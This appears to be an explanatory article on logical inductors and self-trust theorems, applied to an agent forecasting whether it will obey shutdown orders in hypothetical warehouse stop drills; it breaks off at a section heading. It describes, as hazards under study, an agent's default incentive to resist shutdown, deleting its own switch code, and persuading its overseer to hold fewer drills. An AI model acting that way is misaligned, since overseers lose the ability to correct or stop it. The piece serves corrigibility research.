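# Self-trust in logical inductors and an agent's confidence in its future corrigibility

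## Logical inductors and the problem of forecasting one's own shutdown

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to logical statements and refines them as it runs. These statements can be about unproved conjectures, the output of long computations, or the procedure's own present or future probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues defined logical inductors and gave an algorithm for constructing one. They also proved that, roughly speaking, a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs.

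An artificial agent is corrigible if it is disposed to accept correction and shutdown by its overseer (the person or body entitled to give the stop order) without resistance or manipulation. It might lose this disposition after learning more or changing its own code. Whether it can predict that loss depends partly on its beliefs about its own future computations, and logical inductors are the best-developed formal model of such beliefs. However, none of the theorems Garrabrant and colleagues prove about logical inductors concerns shutdown. Applying these theorems to an agent's forecast of its own compliance requires additional modelling, which can fail even where the theorems hold.

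### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual definition of a corrigible agent. Such an agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. This behaviour conflicts with a default incentive, because an agent that maximises a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) can nearly always score higher by continuing to run than by stopping.

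To study the difficulty in miniature, they posed the shutdown problem. It asks for a utility function, for an agent with a shutdown button, that

- rewards shutting down once someone presses the button;
- gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press;
- gives it no incentive to cause the press either;
- rewards building subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands;
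- otherwise leaves the agent to pursue its normal task.

In 2015 they knew of no function that met all five conditions. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) offers a solution that ranks five separate utility functions in strict order of priority, with deference to the human first and the ordinary task last. The proofs cover the off-switch game, a formal model in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or shut itself off. Narrower work, such as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), sets aside honesty and repairing safety measures to focus on how an agent responds to shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

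To meet the condition on successors, an agent has to forecast how the systems it builds will behave. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent about to write the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Before the machines run, the agent has to judge whether they will halt on command. It faces the same question about its own later self. If it acquires hardware or rewrites its code, it becomes a somewhat different system, and its obedience today does not guarantee that this system will obey a stop order. Soares and colleagues conclude that an agent with the most promising utility function they examined would not accept "even the slightest inconvenience" to preserve its shutdown behaviour through such changes.

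The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where several of these researchers worked, later gave a more concrete example of the danger in a text reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Suppose a button switches an agent from one utility function to another, and the agent gains the ability to edit its own source code. By default it will delete the lines that make the switch, because the switch makes the future worse according to its current utility function. The institute was looking for an agent that would keep those lines and put the same button on any machine it built. Such an agent has to compare courses of action partly by how each would affect its later response to the button. If it cannot tell which upgrades would leave it willing to stop, it cannot act on even a sincere preference for staying corrigible. It also cannot give its overseer an informative answer when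 asked whether it will stop next month.

An agent with limited computing power can rarely find out how it will respond to a future stop order by simulating its later self, because the later self will have done more thinking than the present one has time for. Simulating thirty days of its own computation takes about thirty days on the same hardware, and by then the stop order has arrived. Some programs allow shortcuts, but no shortcut works for all of them. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent that an adversary has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable: no algorithm can tell for every program whether it eventually finishes. Over a fixed, finite period, a computer can find the answer. The agent could therefore work out its response to a single stop order on a single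 day if it computed for long enough, but it needs an opinion sooner than that.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire, and an observer who knows exactly which program it runs. The observer may be unsure of the output because they don't know the input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see. This is empirical uncertainty, and only evidence about the coin can remove it. The observer may also be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't worked out the digit. This is logical uncertainty, which they can remove by thinking more, without any new observations.

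Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about logical facts. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and that B is true. In the logician's sense of "implies", every statement then implies B, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rules must therefore be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2, however hard the digit is to compute. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950. One repair is to enforce the rule only after someone has proved the implication, but that gives no guidance on what the probability should be before the proof, which is the only time a forecast is useful.

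A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner accepts as fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. The classical argument for the rules of probability is that reasoners who break them are vulnerable to Dutch books. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) follow the philosopher Ellery Eells in objecting that avoiding every Dutch book is far too strict a test. A bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner does not know can construct a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner passes. The paper's weaker test requires the reasoner to withstand only betting strategies that a computer can work out quickly, and the reasoner may lose money to them as long as its total losses are limited.

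The resulting theory applies to any program whose behaviour matters before anyone can prove what it will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as a way for an agent to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate. The mathematics applies equally to the agent's own later self, which is also a program. The agent may have that program's source code but has not yet computed its output.

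### Beliefs as prices

The construction treats a reasoner as a market. Each logical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ and will buy or sell at that price. The price serves as the reasoner's probability P_n(φ), so a price of 75 cents is a belief of 75 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the record of prices to a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in one column at a time.

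Information arrives from a deductive process, which slowly produces proved theorems. Formally, it is a sequence of finite sets D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner that waited for this list would eventually get every provable sentence right, but the aim is to get them right earlier.

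Pressure to do so comes from traders. A trader is a betting strategy that, each day, takes in all prices up to and including that day's and issues orders to buy or sell. If φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ costs 60 cents. A trader can profit without assessing whether any sentence is true. For example, one simple trader buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other, which exploits the inconsistency between their prices. The theory considers only efficiently computable traders, those that can write out their strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

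Traders must also be continuous, which means that a tiny change in prices can produce only a tiny change in their orders. This is required because the day's orders depend on the day's prices, and the reasoner needs to take those orders into account when setting the prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was under 50 cents and sold one share otherwise would win at every possible price. At 49 cents, for example, the sentence is true and the share the trader bought pays a dollar, while at 50 cents the sentence is false and the trader keeps the money from the share it sold. A continuous trader cannot jump from buying to selling. Between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

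Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so bets on them never pay out. The test for whether a trader beats the market therefore uses the value of its holdings in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to each sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if the value of its accumulated holdings, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

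Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader who buys one share a day. Until the deductive process lists the theorem, a world in which the sentence is false still counts as plausible, and in that world the trader has lost 50 cents for each day so far. Once the theorem is listed, such worlds are no longer plausible, so every share the trader holds is worth a dollar and each new one brings a gain of 50 cents. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit. A trader can also exploit a market without holding shares in any provable sentence. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable although neither φ nor ψ is, and that a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each. After "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares it bought for five dollars are worth at least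 ten dollars in every plausible world.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the given deductive process. Many results, including the theorems on self-trust, follow from this criterion because a trader could exploit the market if prices ignored a pattern that a fast program can detect. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, long before it could compute the digit.

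### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that constructs one for any deductive process. The algorithm combines all the traders into one pool and sets prices so that the pool gains almost nothing.

The algorithm builds the pool from a list of every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit. On day n, it runs each program it has reached for as many steps as the limit allows. If the program outputs a valid trading strategy, the algorithm uses it, and otherwise that trader makes no trades that day. The list includes every efficiently computable trader. The kth trader joins the pool on day k in many copies, with loss caps of one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on. When a trade could break a copy's cap in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the trade down. The copy of trader k with a cap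 of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b) in the pool. These weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never be down by more than two dollars.

If any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, then so does the pool. The successful trader's losses are bounded, so one of its copies has a cap high enough that it never takes effect. The pool receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and the rest of the pool can lose at most two dollars in total. So it is enough to find prices that keep this one combined trader from exploiting the market.

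Those prices come from a fixed point. Starting from any set of prices, an adjustment raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1 dollar. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. If the pool would still buy a sentence at those prices, its price must be one dollar, and if the pool would still sell it, its price must be zero. Neither trade can make money in any world. For example, suppose the pool's order for a single sentence is twice the gap between 60 cents and the price, so that it buys 0.2 shares at 50 cents. The adjustment then leaves the price unchanged only at 60 cents, where the pool orders nothing.

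Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist but does not provide a way to find them. The algorithm searches through all finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the pool can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. This limits the gain to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and at most a dollar in total. Therefore, neither the pool nor any trader in it exploits the market.

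The search is far too slow to be practical, and its inventors say they do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can run but which has served as a standard for methods that computers can run. They also note that the algorithm makes no decisions. A logical inductor can supply an agent's beliefs, but the agent needs a separate rule to turn those beliefs into actions, and the logical induction criterion does not constrain that rule.

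### Putting a price on one's own compliance

To apply this to shutdown, let C_n be the sentence "in episode n the agent stops when ordered to", where the episodes are the occasions on which the agent will face a stop order. On day n, the agent forecasts its compliance in episode n with the probability P_n(C_n). Episode n takes place on a later day f(n), where f is a deferral function. This means that f(n) is always greater than n and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n), or, loosely, by about the time day f(n) arrives. For example, f(n) = n + 10 and f(n) = 2^n are both deferral functions.

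Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and its overseer schedules a series of stop drills, with drill n on day f(n) = 10n. Let C_3 be the sentence that the agent stops in drill 3, which happens on day 30. On day 3 the agent's forecast P_3(C_3) is 0.70, so a trader can buy a share of C_3 for 70 cents. If the agent stops when the order comes on day 30, the record of its computation amounts to a proof of C_3. The deductive process eventually lists that proof, and the trader makes 30 cents. If the agent keeps working, the trader loses the 70 cents. The agent keeps thinking about C_3 between day 3 and the drill, and by day 30 its probability P_30(C_3) may be 0.98 or 0.05. The self-trust theorems relate the agent's early forecasts, P_n(C_n), to its later ones, P_f(n)(C_n).

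This picture rests on two assumptions about the agent. The first is that C_n is a logical sentence, so the agent, its surroundings and the arrival of the order must all belong to one fully specified computation. Empirical questions, such as whether a cable to the off switch has corroded, fall outside that computation. The second is that the sentences C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on form an efficiently computable sequence, meaning that a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. This is easy to satisfy because writing C_n requires only the text of the agent's program, a description of the drill and the drill's number. It doesn't require running the agent, though deciding whether C_n is true may be hard.

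C_n is also much narrower than corrigibility. An agent could stop in every drill, making C_n true each time, but persuade its overseer between drills to hold fewer of them. This would violate the condition against preventing the press of the button. A high P_n(C_n) also does not ensure compliance, because it is only a belief, and what the agent does on day f(n) determines whether C_n is true.

Most of the theory's guarantees about such forecasts are asymptotic, meaning that the error tends to zero as the days go by. For instance, if the agent does stop in every drill and each C_n is provable, then P_n(C_n) tends to 1. For any margin of error, there is some day after which every forecast falls within that margin of 1, but the guarantee puts no limit on how late that day may come. A market that gave C_n a probability of 1 percent throughout the first million drills could still satisfy the criterion,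 because the traders who bet against it in that period made only a finite profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule bounds the wait for all theorems at once. The lack of a bound matters most for an agent whose stopping routine has to work on one particular day.

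## What the self-trust theorems say

The self-trust theorems describe what a logical inductor believes on day n about what it will believe on a later day f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues prove four of these, along with three theorems about its beliefs about its present beliefs. All seven hold for any logical inductor and any efficiently computable sequence, so they apply to the sentences C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on if the two modelling assumptions above are met. The stop drills and the example figures are not in the paper, but illustrate what the theorems imply for an agent whose beliefs about its own compliance come from a logical inductor.

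### Expected values of numbers not yet computed

On day 3, the warehouse agent may need to estimate what its forecast for drill 3 will be on day 30. That forecast, P_30(C_3), is a number, but a logical inductor assigns probabilities only to sentences. A specific program outputs the number, but the agent has not had time to run it.

Garrabrant and colleagues call such a quantity a logically uncertain variable. It is a formula with one blank, and the background theory proves that exactly one number fills the blank correctly. The theory must be able to describe computations, as Peano arithmetic can. The theorems here use variables whose values lie between 0 and 1. Quotation marks distinguish a description from its value. "P_30(C_3)" is the text of a program and its input, which the agent can write down on day 3, while P_30(C_3) is the number the program outputs.

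The agent's expected value for a variable X on day n is an average of n probabilities:

E_n(X) = (1/n) · [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")]

Suppose that on day 4 the agent assigns probabilities of 1.00, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 to the claims that X exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Its expected value for X is 2.80/4 = 0.70. The estimate becomes finer each day. If the agent knew X exactly, its estimate on day n would be within 1/n of the true value.

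The expected value of X is defined as an average of probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. A more obvious definition would cut the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, multiply each interval's value by its probability and add the results. That total could exceed 1, because an agent that had not yet learned that X has only one value might put a high probability on several intervals at once.

Sentences fit into the same scheme through the indicator variable 1(φ), which equals 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. Its expected value ought to match the probability of φ, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences it eventually does:

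E_n(1(φ_n)) ≈ P_n(φ_n)

Here and in the theorems, x_n ≈ y_n means that x_n − y_n tends to zero as n grows, and x_n ≳ y_n means that any amount by which x_n falls short of y_n tends to zero.

### Thresholds without a jump

The strongest theorem concerns cases in which the agent's later forecast exceeds some threshold. An ordinary yes-or-no test jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and continuous traders cannot act on a jump. The continuous threshold indicator, written Ind_δ(x > y), replaces the jump with a ramp of width δ:

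- it equals 0 if x is at most y;
- it equals (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ;
- it equals 1 if x is greater than y + δ.

With a threshold of 0.95 and a width of 0.02, the indicator is 0 for a forecast of 0.95, 0.5 for 0.96, and 1 for 0.98. It has no false positives, since it is above zero only when the forecast x exceeds the threshold y.

The threshold can vary from day to day and depend on the agent's own beliefs. A sequence of numbers is generable from the market if a fast program can write down, for each day n, a continuous formula that yields the nth number from the prices up to that day. For example, a threshold of today's forecast plus 0.05 is generable.

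### Beliefs about present beliefs

The first theorem, Introspection, compares the agent's forecast with its beliefs about that forecast. Let φ_n be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, let a_n and b_n be lower and upper limits generable from the market, and let δ_n be an efficiently computable sequence of positive margins that shrinks to zero. Then there is a sequence of positive errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that for every n:

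- if P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(φ_n) lies outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

Suppose the agent's forecast P_n(C_n) is 0.70 and the limits are 0.65 and 0.75. For large n, the agent is almost certain that its forecast lies between those limits. If the forecast were 0.80, the agent would be almost certain that it lies outside them. The theorem gives no guarantee for a forecast within the margin δ_n of either limit, such as exactly 0.75.

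The agent has to learn what its own probabilities are. The algorithm described earlier finds all of a day's prices together, as a single fixed point, so it can't look up the price of C_n before pricing a claim about that price. On any particular day the agent may be badly wrong about its own forecast. It becomes accurate because claims of the same form come up day after day, and traders profit from any error that persists.

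The proof uses a combination of shares that is worth nothing in every consistent world. The combination is a bet against the sentence "a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n", multiplied by a continuous indicator that the forecast P_n(φ_n) lies between a_n and b_n. If the forecast is within these limits, the sentence is true and the bet pays nothing; otherwise, the indicator is zero. A trader could exploit a market that kept pricing this combination well away from zero, so its price must tend to zero. When the forecast is far enough inside the limits for the indicator to equal 1, the price of the bet itself must be close to zero, so the agent gives the sentence a probability close to 1.

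The other two theorems about present beliefs use expected values instead of limits. Expectations of Probabilities covers any efficiently computable sequence of sentences:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_n(φ_n)")

The left side is the agent's forecast and the right side is its estimate of that forecast. Iterated Expectations is the same result for an efficiently computable sequence of logically uncertain variables X_n:

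E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_n(X_n)")

Both have short proofs. In every consistent world, the description in quotation marks has the same value as the number it describes, so the difference between them is worth zero and its price must tend to zero.

### Beliefs about later beliefs

Let f be a deferral function. According to Expected Future Expectations, today's expected value for a variable matches today's estimate of the expected value on day f(n):

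E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n)")

No Expected Net Update is the corresponding theorem for sentences:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)")

If φ_n is C_n, this means the agent's forecast today comes to equal the average of the forecasts it might hold when the stop order arrives, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The agent can be sure that its forecast will change, but it can't keep expecting it to rise on average, or to fall on average, in episode after episode. If it can foresee its later forecasts, it learns to adopt them now, so it can't keep reporting 0.90 while knowing that it will have settled on 0.70 by the day of the drill.

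Classical probability theory has a similar identity, which Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate with a murder inquiry. A reasoner who may find a piece of evidence e tomorrow already satisfies

Pr(Scarlet) = Pr(Scarlet | e) · Pr(e) + Pr(Scarlet | not e) · Pr(not e)

where "Scarlet" is the claim that Miss Scarlet did it. If there is an even chance of finding evidence that would raise the probability of her guilt to 0.9, and its absence would lower the probability to 0.3, then the probability today must be 0.6.

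This equation holds exactly, and from the start, for anyone who obeys the rules of probability. For a reasoner who updates on evidence in the standard way, it means that present belief equals expected later belief. It covers only changes in belief that come from new observations. A logical inductor also revises its probabilities by computing for longer, and on any given day those probabilities may break the rules from which the classical equation follows. It therefore learns its version of the equation over time, and the two sides may differ widely on early days.

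### Why the two forecasts must agree

The proof of No Expected Net Update has two steps. The first considers day f(n), when P_f(n)(C_n) is the agent's current probability for C_n. Expectations of Probabilities then applies, so the agent's estimate of P_f(n)(C_n) on that day is close to the actual value.

The theorem cannot be applied directly here, because it matches the nth sentence with day n, whereas C_n now comes up on day f(n). The proof therefore builds a new list, with C_n in position f(n) and a contradiction in every unused position. If drills fall on day f(n) = 10n, C_3 moves to position 30 and contradictions fill positions 31 to 39. A program must write down the entry for position m in time polynomial in m, which requires checking whether m = f(n) for some n. This is why the definition of a deferral function limits the time needed to compute f(n).

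The second step carries the agreement back from day f(n) to day n. It uses a theorem called Expectation Preemptive Learning. Let B_n be a sequence of combinations of logically uncertain variables, generable from the market and bounded in size. Then

lim inf E_n(B_n) = lim inf [highest value of E_m(B_n) over all days m ≥ n]

lim sup E_n(B_n) = lim sup [lowest value of E_m(B_n) over all days m ≥ n]

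where each limit is taken as n grows. Roughly, the lim inf of a sequence is the lowest level to which it keeps returning, and the lim sup is the highest. By the first equation, the price of B_n on day n cannot keep returning to a level clearly below one that every later B_n will at some point reach. The second equation similarly limits overpricing.

To finish the proof, let B_n be the difference between the indicator variable for C_n and the variable "P_f(n)(C_n)". The first step shows that this difference has a price close to zero on day f(n). Expectation Preemptive Learning then implies that its price on day n also tends to zero, so today's forecast and today's estimate of the later forecast agree in the limit.

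A trader enforces this agreement by buying low and selling high. Suppose the agent's forecast for C_n is 0.85, but it expects its forecast on day f(n) to be 0.90. The trader buys a share of C_n for 85 cents and sells, for 90 cents, a bundle of shares whose payoff is the later forecast. This puts it 5 cents ahead. If the later forecast is 0.60, then on day f(n) the trader sells its share of C_n for 60 cents, buys back the bundle for about 60 cents, and keeps its 5 cents. It would also keep the 5 cents if the later forecast were 1.00. After closing both positions, the trader holds nothing whose value depends on whether the agent stops.

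This alone isn't enough to exploit the market, because a trader with many unfinished deals can keep going further into debt. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that spends a dollar on each day n and gets two dollars back on day 4n. Every deal doubles its money, but by day n it has spent n dollars and received only about n/2, so its debt grows without limit.

The trader in the proof therefore keeps the total size of its open deals below a fixed limit and commits more money only as earlier deals close. If the mispricing never stops, the trader still makes unlimited profits, but it may make them very slowly. In the warehouse, a deal that opens on day 1 closes on day 10, one that opens on day 10 closes on day 100, and one that opens on day 100 closes on day 1,000, so a trader that committed its whole budget each time would complete three deals in the first thousand days.

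### From matching averages to trust

An agent could satisfy No Expected Net Update while having no confidence in its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) describe a reasoner that expects to work out the truth about a sentence and then to "react insanely" to it. In the case of shutdown, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to stop or not, and is sure that by day f(n) it will have found the answer and will believe the opposite. It will then give C_n a probability of 0 if it is going to stop and 1 if it isn't. Its possible later forecasts average 0.5, which matches its forecast today.

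Philosophers face a related problem when they try to define deference to an expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) consider experts who are not certain that they deserve deference. The most popular principles, which they call "Reflection"-style, are inconsistent for such experts. The usual repair is consistent, but it lets a person defer to someone they regard as an anti-expert, much as the agent above regards its later self. Dorst and colleagues propose a middle way.

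For logical inductors, the remedy is to compare the two forecasts within particular groups of cases as well as on average. The conditional form of No Expected Net Update does this with a weight w_f(n) between 0 and 1, which must be generable from the market:

E_n("X_n · w_f(n)") ≈ E_n("E_f(n)(X_n) · w_f(n)")

The agent may not know the weight on day n, but by day f(n) it can calculate the weight from its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of X_n as the value of a bundle of goods, with a weight that picks out the cases in which the agent will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents. Dividing both sides by the expected weight shows that, if the agent supposes it will later value the bundle above 70 cents, its estimate of what the bundle is worth equals its estimate of what it will later think the bundle is worth.

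An agent that expects to believe the opposite of the truth fails this test. Let the weight be 1 when its later forecast for C_n is well above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. In every case with weight 1, the agent expects that it will later be certain of stopping but will not stop, so the left side is 0. The right side is 0.5, because the later forecast is 1 in these cases and they have a total probability of 0.5. No logical inductor can keep such beliefs about an efficiently computable sequence of episodes.

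The proof has the same two steps as before. On day f(n) the weight is a known number, so multiplying both sides of Iterated Expectations by it preserves the agreement. Expectation Preemptive Learning then carries the result back to day n.

### The Self-Trust theorem

The last theorem uses the continuous threshold indicator as the weight. Let f be a deferral function, φ_n an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, δ_n an efficiently computable sequence of positive widths, and p_n a sequence of probabilities generable from the market. Then

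E_n("1(φ_n) · Ind_δn(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)") ≳ p_n · E_n("Ind_δn(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n)")

Apart from the ramp at the threshold, the left side is the probability, as of today, that φ_n is true and that the agent will later give it a probability above p_n. The right side is p_n multiplied by the probability that the agent will later give φ_n a probability above p_n. Dividing one by the other gives the informal version:

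P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the agent supposes that it will later assign φ a probability above p, then under that supposition it already assigns φ a probability of at least p, with an error that vanishes over time. This holds even if the agent currently considers φ unlikely.

The inequality follows from the conditional form of No Expected Net Update, which implies that the left side is close to the expected value of the product of the later forecast and the indicator. The indicator is above zero only when the later forecast exceeds p_n, so replacing the forecast with p_n cannot increase this expected value. That replacement gives the right side.

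Garrabrant and colleagues state the theorem as a product because the informal version would divide by zero if the agent assigned probability zero to having the later belief. They use a ramp instead of a sharp threshold, which would make the inequality false for some sentences that refer to their own later probability.

Self-Trust applies to refusal as well as compliance, because the negations of C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on also form an efficiently computable sequence. If the agent supposes that on the day of the drill it will be more than 95 percent sure that it will keep working, then under that supposition it must already consider it at least about 95 percent likely that it will keep working.

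Both sides of the inequality are expected values on day n, so Self-Trust describes the agent's present opinion of its later forecast, not whether that forecast will be correct.

### A forecast of 0.9

Suppose that on day 5 the agent's forecast for drill 5, which is due on day 50, is 0.9. The agent has not finished checking its stopping routine. It assigns probability 0.75 to the check succeeding, in which case its forecast on day 50 will be 1.0, and probability 0.25 to the check being inconclusive, in which case that forecast will be 0.6. Because the theorems are asymptotic, the calculation treats these figures as typical of days late enough for the errors to be negligible.

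The average of the possible later forecasts is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. This equals the forecast on day 5, as No Expected Net Update requires.

We can now apply Self-Trust with p = 0.95 and a ramp of width 0.01. The indicator is 1 if the later forecast is 1.0 and 0 if it is 0.6, so its expected value is 0.75. The right side of the inequality is 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125. The agent must therefore give a probability of at least 0.7125 to the claim that the check succeeds and the agent stops. Dividing by 0.75 shows that on day 5 the agent must think it is at least 95 percent likely to stop if the check succeeds.

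The conditional form of No Expected Net Update replaces this lower bound with an exact figure. The claim that the check succeeds and the agent stops must have a probability of 1.0 × 0.75 = 0.75, which means the agent is already certain that it will stop if the check succeeds. That leaves 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for the claim that the check is inconclusive and the agent stops. Dividing by 0.25, the probability that the check is inconclusive, gives 0.6, the forecast the agent expects to hold in that case.

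A second agent could have the same forecast today and expect the same later forecasts with the same probabilities, yet not trust them:

| Forecast on day 50 | Probability on day 5 of holding it | Probability of holding it and stopping (trusting agent) | Probability of holding it and stopping (distrustful agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

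The distrustful agent expects to stop only about 87 percent of the time (0.65/0.75) when its later self is certain it will stop, and every time when its later self is only 60 percent sure. The two errors cancel in the total, so No Expected Net Update allows these beliefs, but Self-Trust rules them out because 0.65 is less than 0.7125.

A trader can profit from the distrustful agent without knowing whether it will stop. On day 5 the trader pays 65 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the later forecast is 1.0 and the agent stops. It also sells 0.95 of a share that pays a dollar if the later forecast is 1.0, for 0.95 × 75 = 71.25 cents, which leaves it 6.25 cents ahead. If the forecast on day 50 is 1.0, the trader sells the first share for a dollar and buys back the 0.95 of a share for 95 cents, gaining 5 cents more. If the forecast is 0.6, both shares are worthless and the trader keeps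 the 6.25 cents. If the agent repeated this pattern in drill after drill, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so the agent's beliefs could not come from a logical inductor.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

A reasoner that relied only on proof could not trust its later conclusions in this general way. By Löb's theorem (set out in *Math for AI safety*), if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it also proves φ. Such a reasoner could therefore prove "if I prove that I will stop, then I will stop" only if it could already prove that it will stop. If it could prove the same principle for every sentence, including a contradiction, it would be inconsistent, as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the resulting obstacle for an AI considering a new version of its own code. A mathematical system can prove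 the soundness only of weaker systems, so the AI could not prove the soundness of a version that trusted as much mathematics as it does. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the obstacle by replacing "I will prove φ" with "I will give φ a probability above p", and "φ is true" with "φ has a probability of at least about p". Self-Trust holds only up to a vanishing error and gives the agent only limited-precision access to its later probability, so it never supplies the exact implication that Löb's theorem requires. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues called this form of self-trust "worthy of a full paper in its own right" but did not pursue it in depth.

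## A stopping routine forecast many times and needed once

Self-trust brings the agent's early forecasts into line with its later ones, but both may be wrong. Whether they become accurate depends on what the agent can learn about its stopping routine. The simplest case is a routine that never changes and doesn't use the agent's beliefs. In the warehouse, it might be a block of code that reads the order and the positions of the vehicles, then cuts the power to the motors. The agent computes its forecast P_n(C_n) elsewhere in the program and the routine never reads it, so the agent predicts the routine much as an outside observer would.

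Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about how a logical inductor learns to predict a long list of sentences, but they don't apply them to stop orders. To do so, we need our two earlier modelling assumptions, that each C_n is a logical sentence and that a fast program can write down the whole list. We also need each C_n to be decidable, meaning the background theory can prove or refute it. This holds here because every drill ends after a fixed time and leaves a record.

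### Routines that always work or always fail

The theorem called Provability Induction covers lists on which every sentence has the same fate. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ 1

and if every sentence on the list is refutable, then P_n(φ_n) ≈ 0. So if the warehouse routine works in every drill, the agent's forecast of its own compliance tends to 1, and if the routine fails in every drill, the forecast tends to 0. An agent with a broken routine learns that it won't stop, and its overseer could find this out by asking for the forecast.

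The agent can come to expect its stopping routine to work without a general proof, as long as the routine does work each time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. Running the program on one input proves the claim for that input, so the claims for inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on are all theorems, and a logical inductor comes to believe them.

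The proof again uses a trader, which waits until the forecast for some drill falls below 0.90, buys one share of that C_n, and holds it until the record of the drill comes in. The share then pays a dollar, so the trader gains at least 10 cents and starts again. It holds at most one share at a time, so it never risks more than a dollar. If the forecast fell below 0.90 in infinitely many episodes, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The same argument works for any other level below 1.

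The agent makes these forecasts long before the drills take place. If drill n is on day 10n, then on day 1,000 the agent has seen the results of only 100 drills when it forecasts drill 1,000, which is still 9,000 days away. According to a companion theorem, Persistence of Knowledge, once the agent has learned such a pattern, its probability for C_n stays close to 1 on every day from day n onwards, including the day of the drill.

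The agent can also learn a mixed record if a fast program can generate the pattern. Suppose the routine fails in every hundredth drill, when a scheduled backup locks the motor controls. A fast program can then list the negation of C_n for every hundredth drill and C_n for the rest. Every sentence on this list is a theorem, so the agent comes to believe them all. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the sum of the probabilities of a sentence and its negation approaches 1, so the forecast tends to 0 for every hundredth drill and to 1 for the rest.

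### Failures at a rate of one percent

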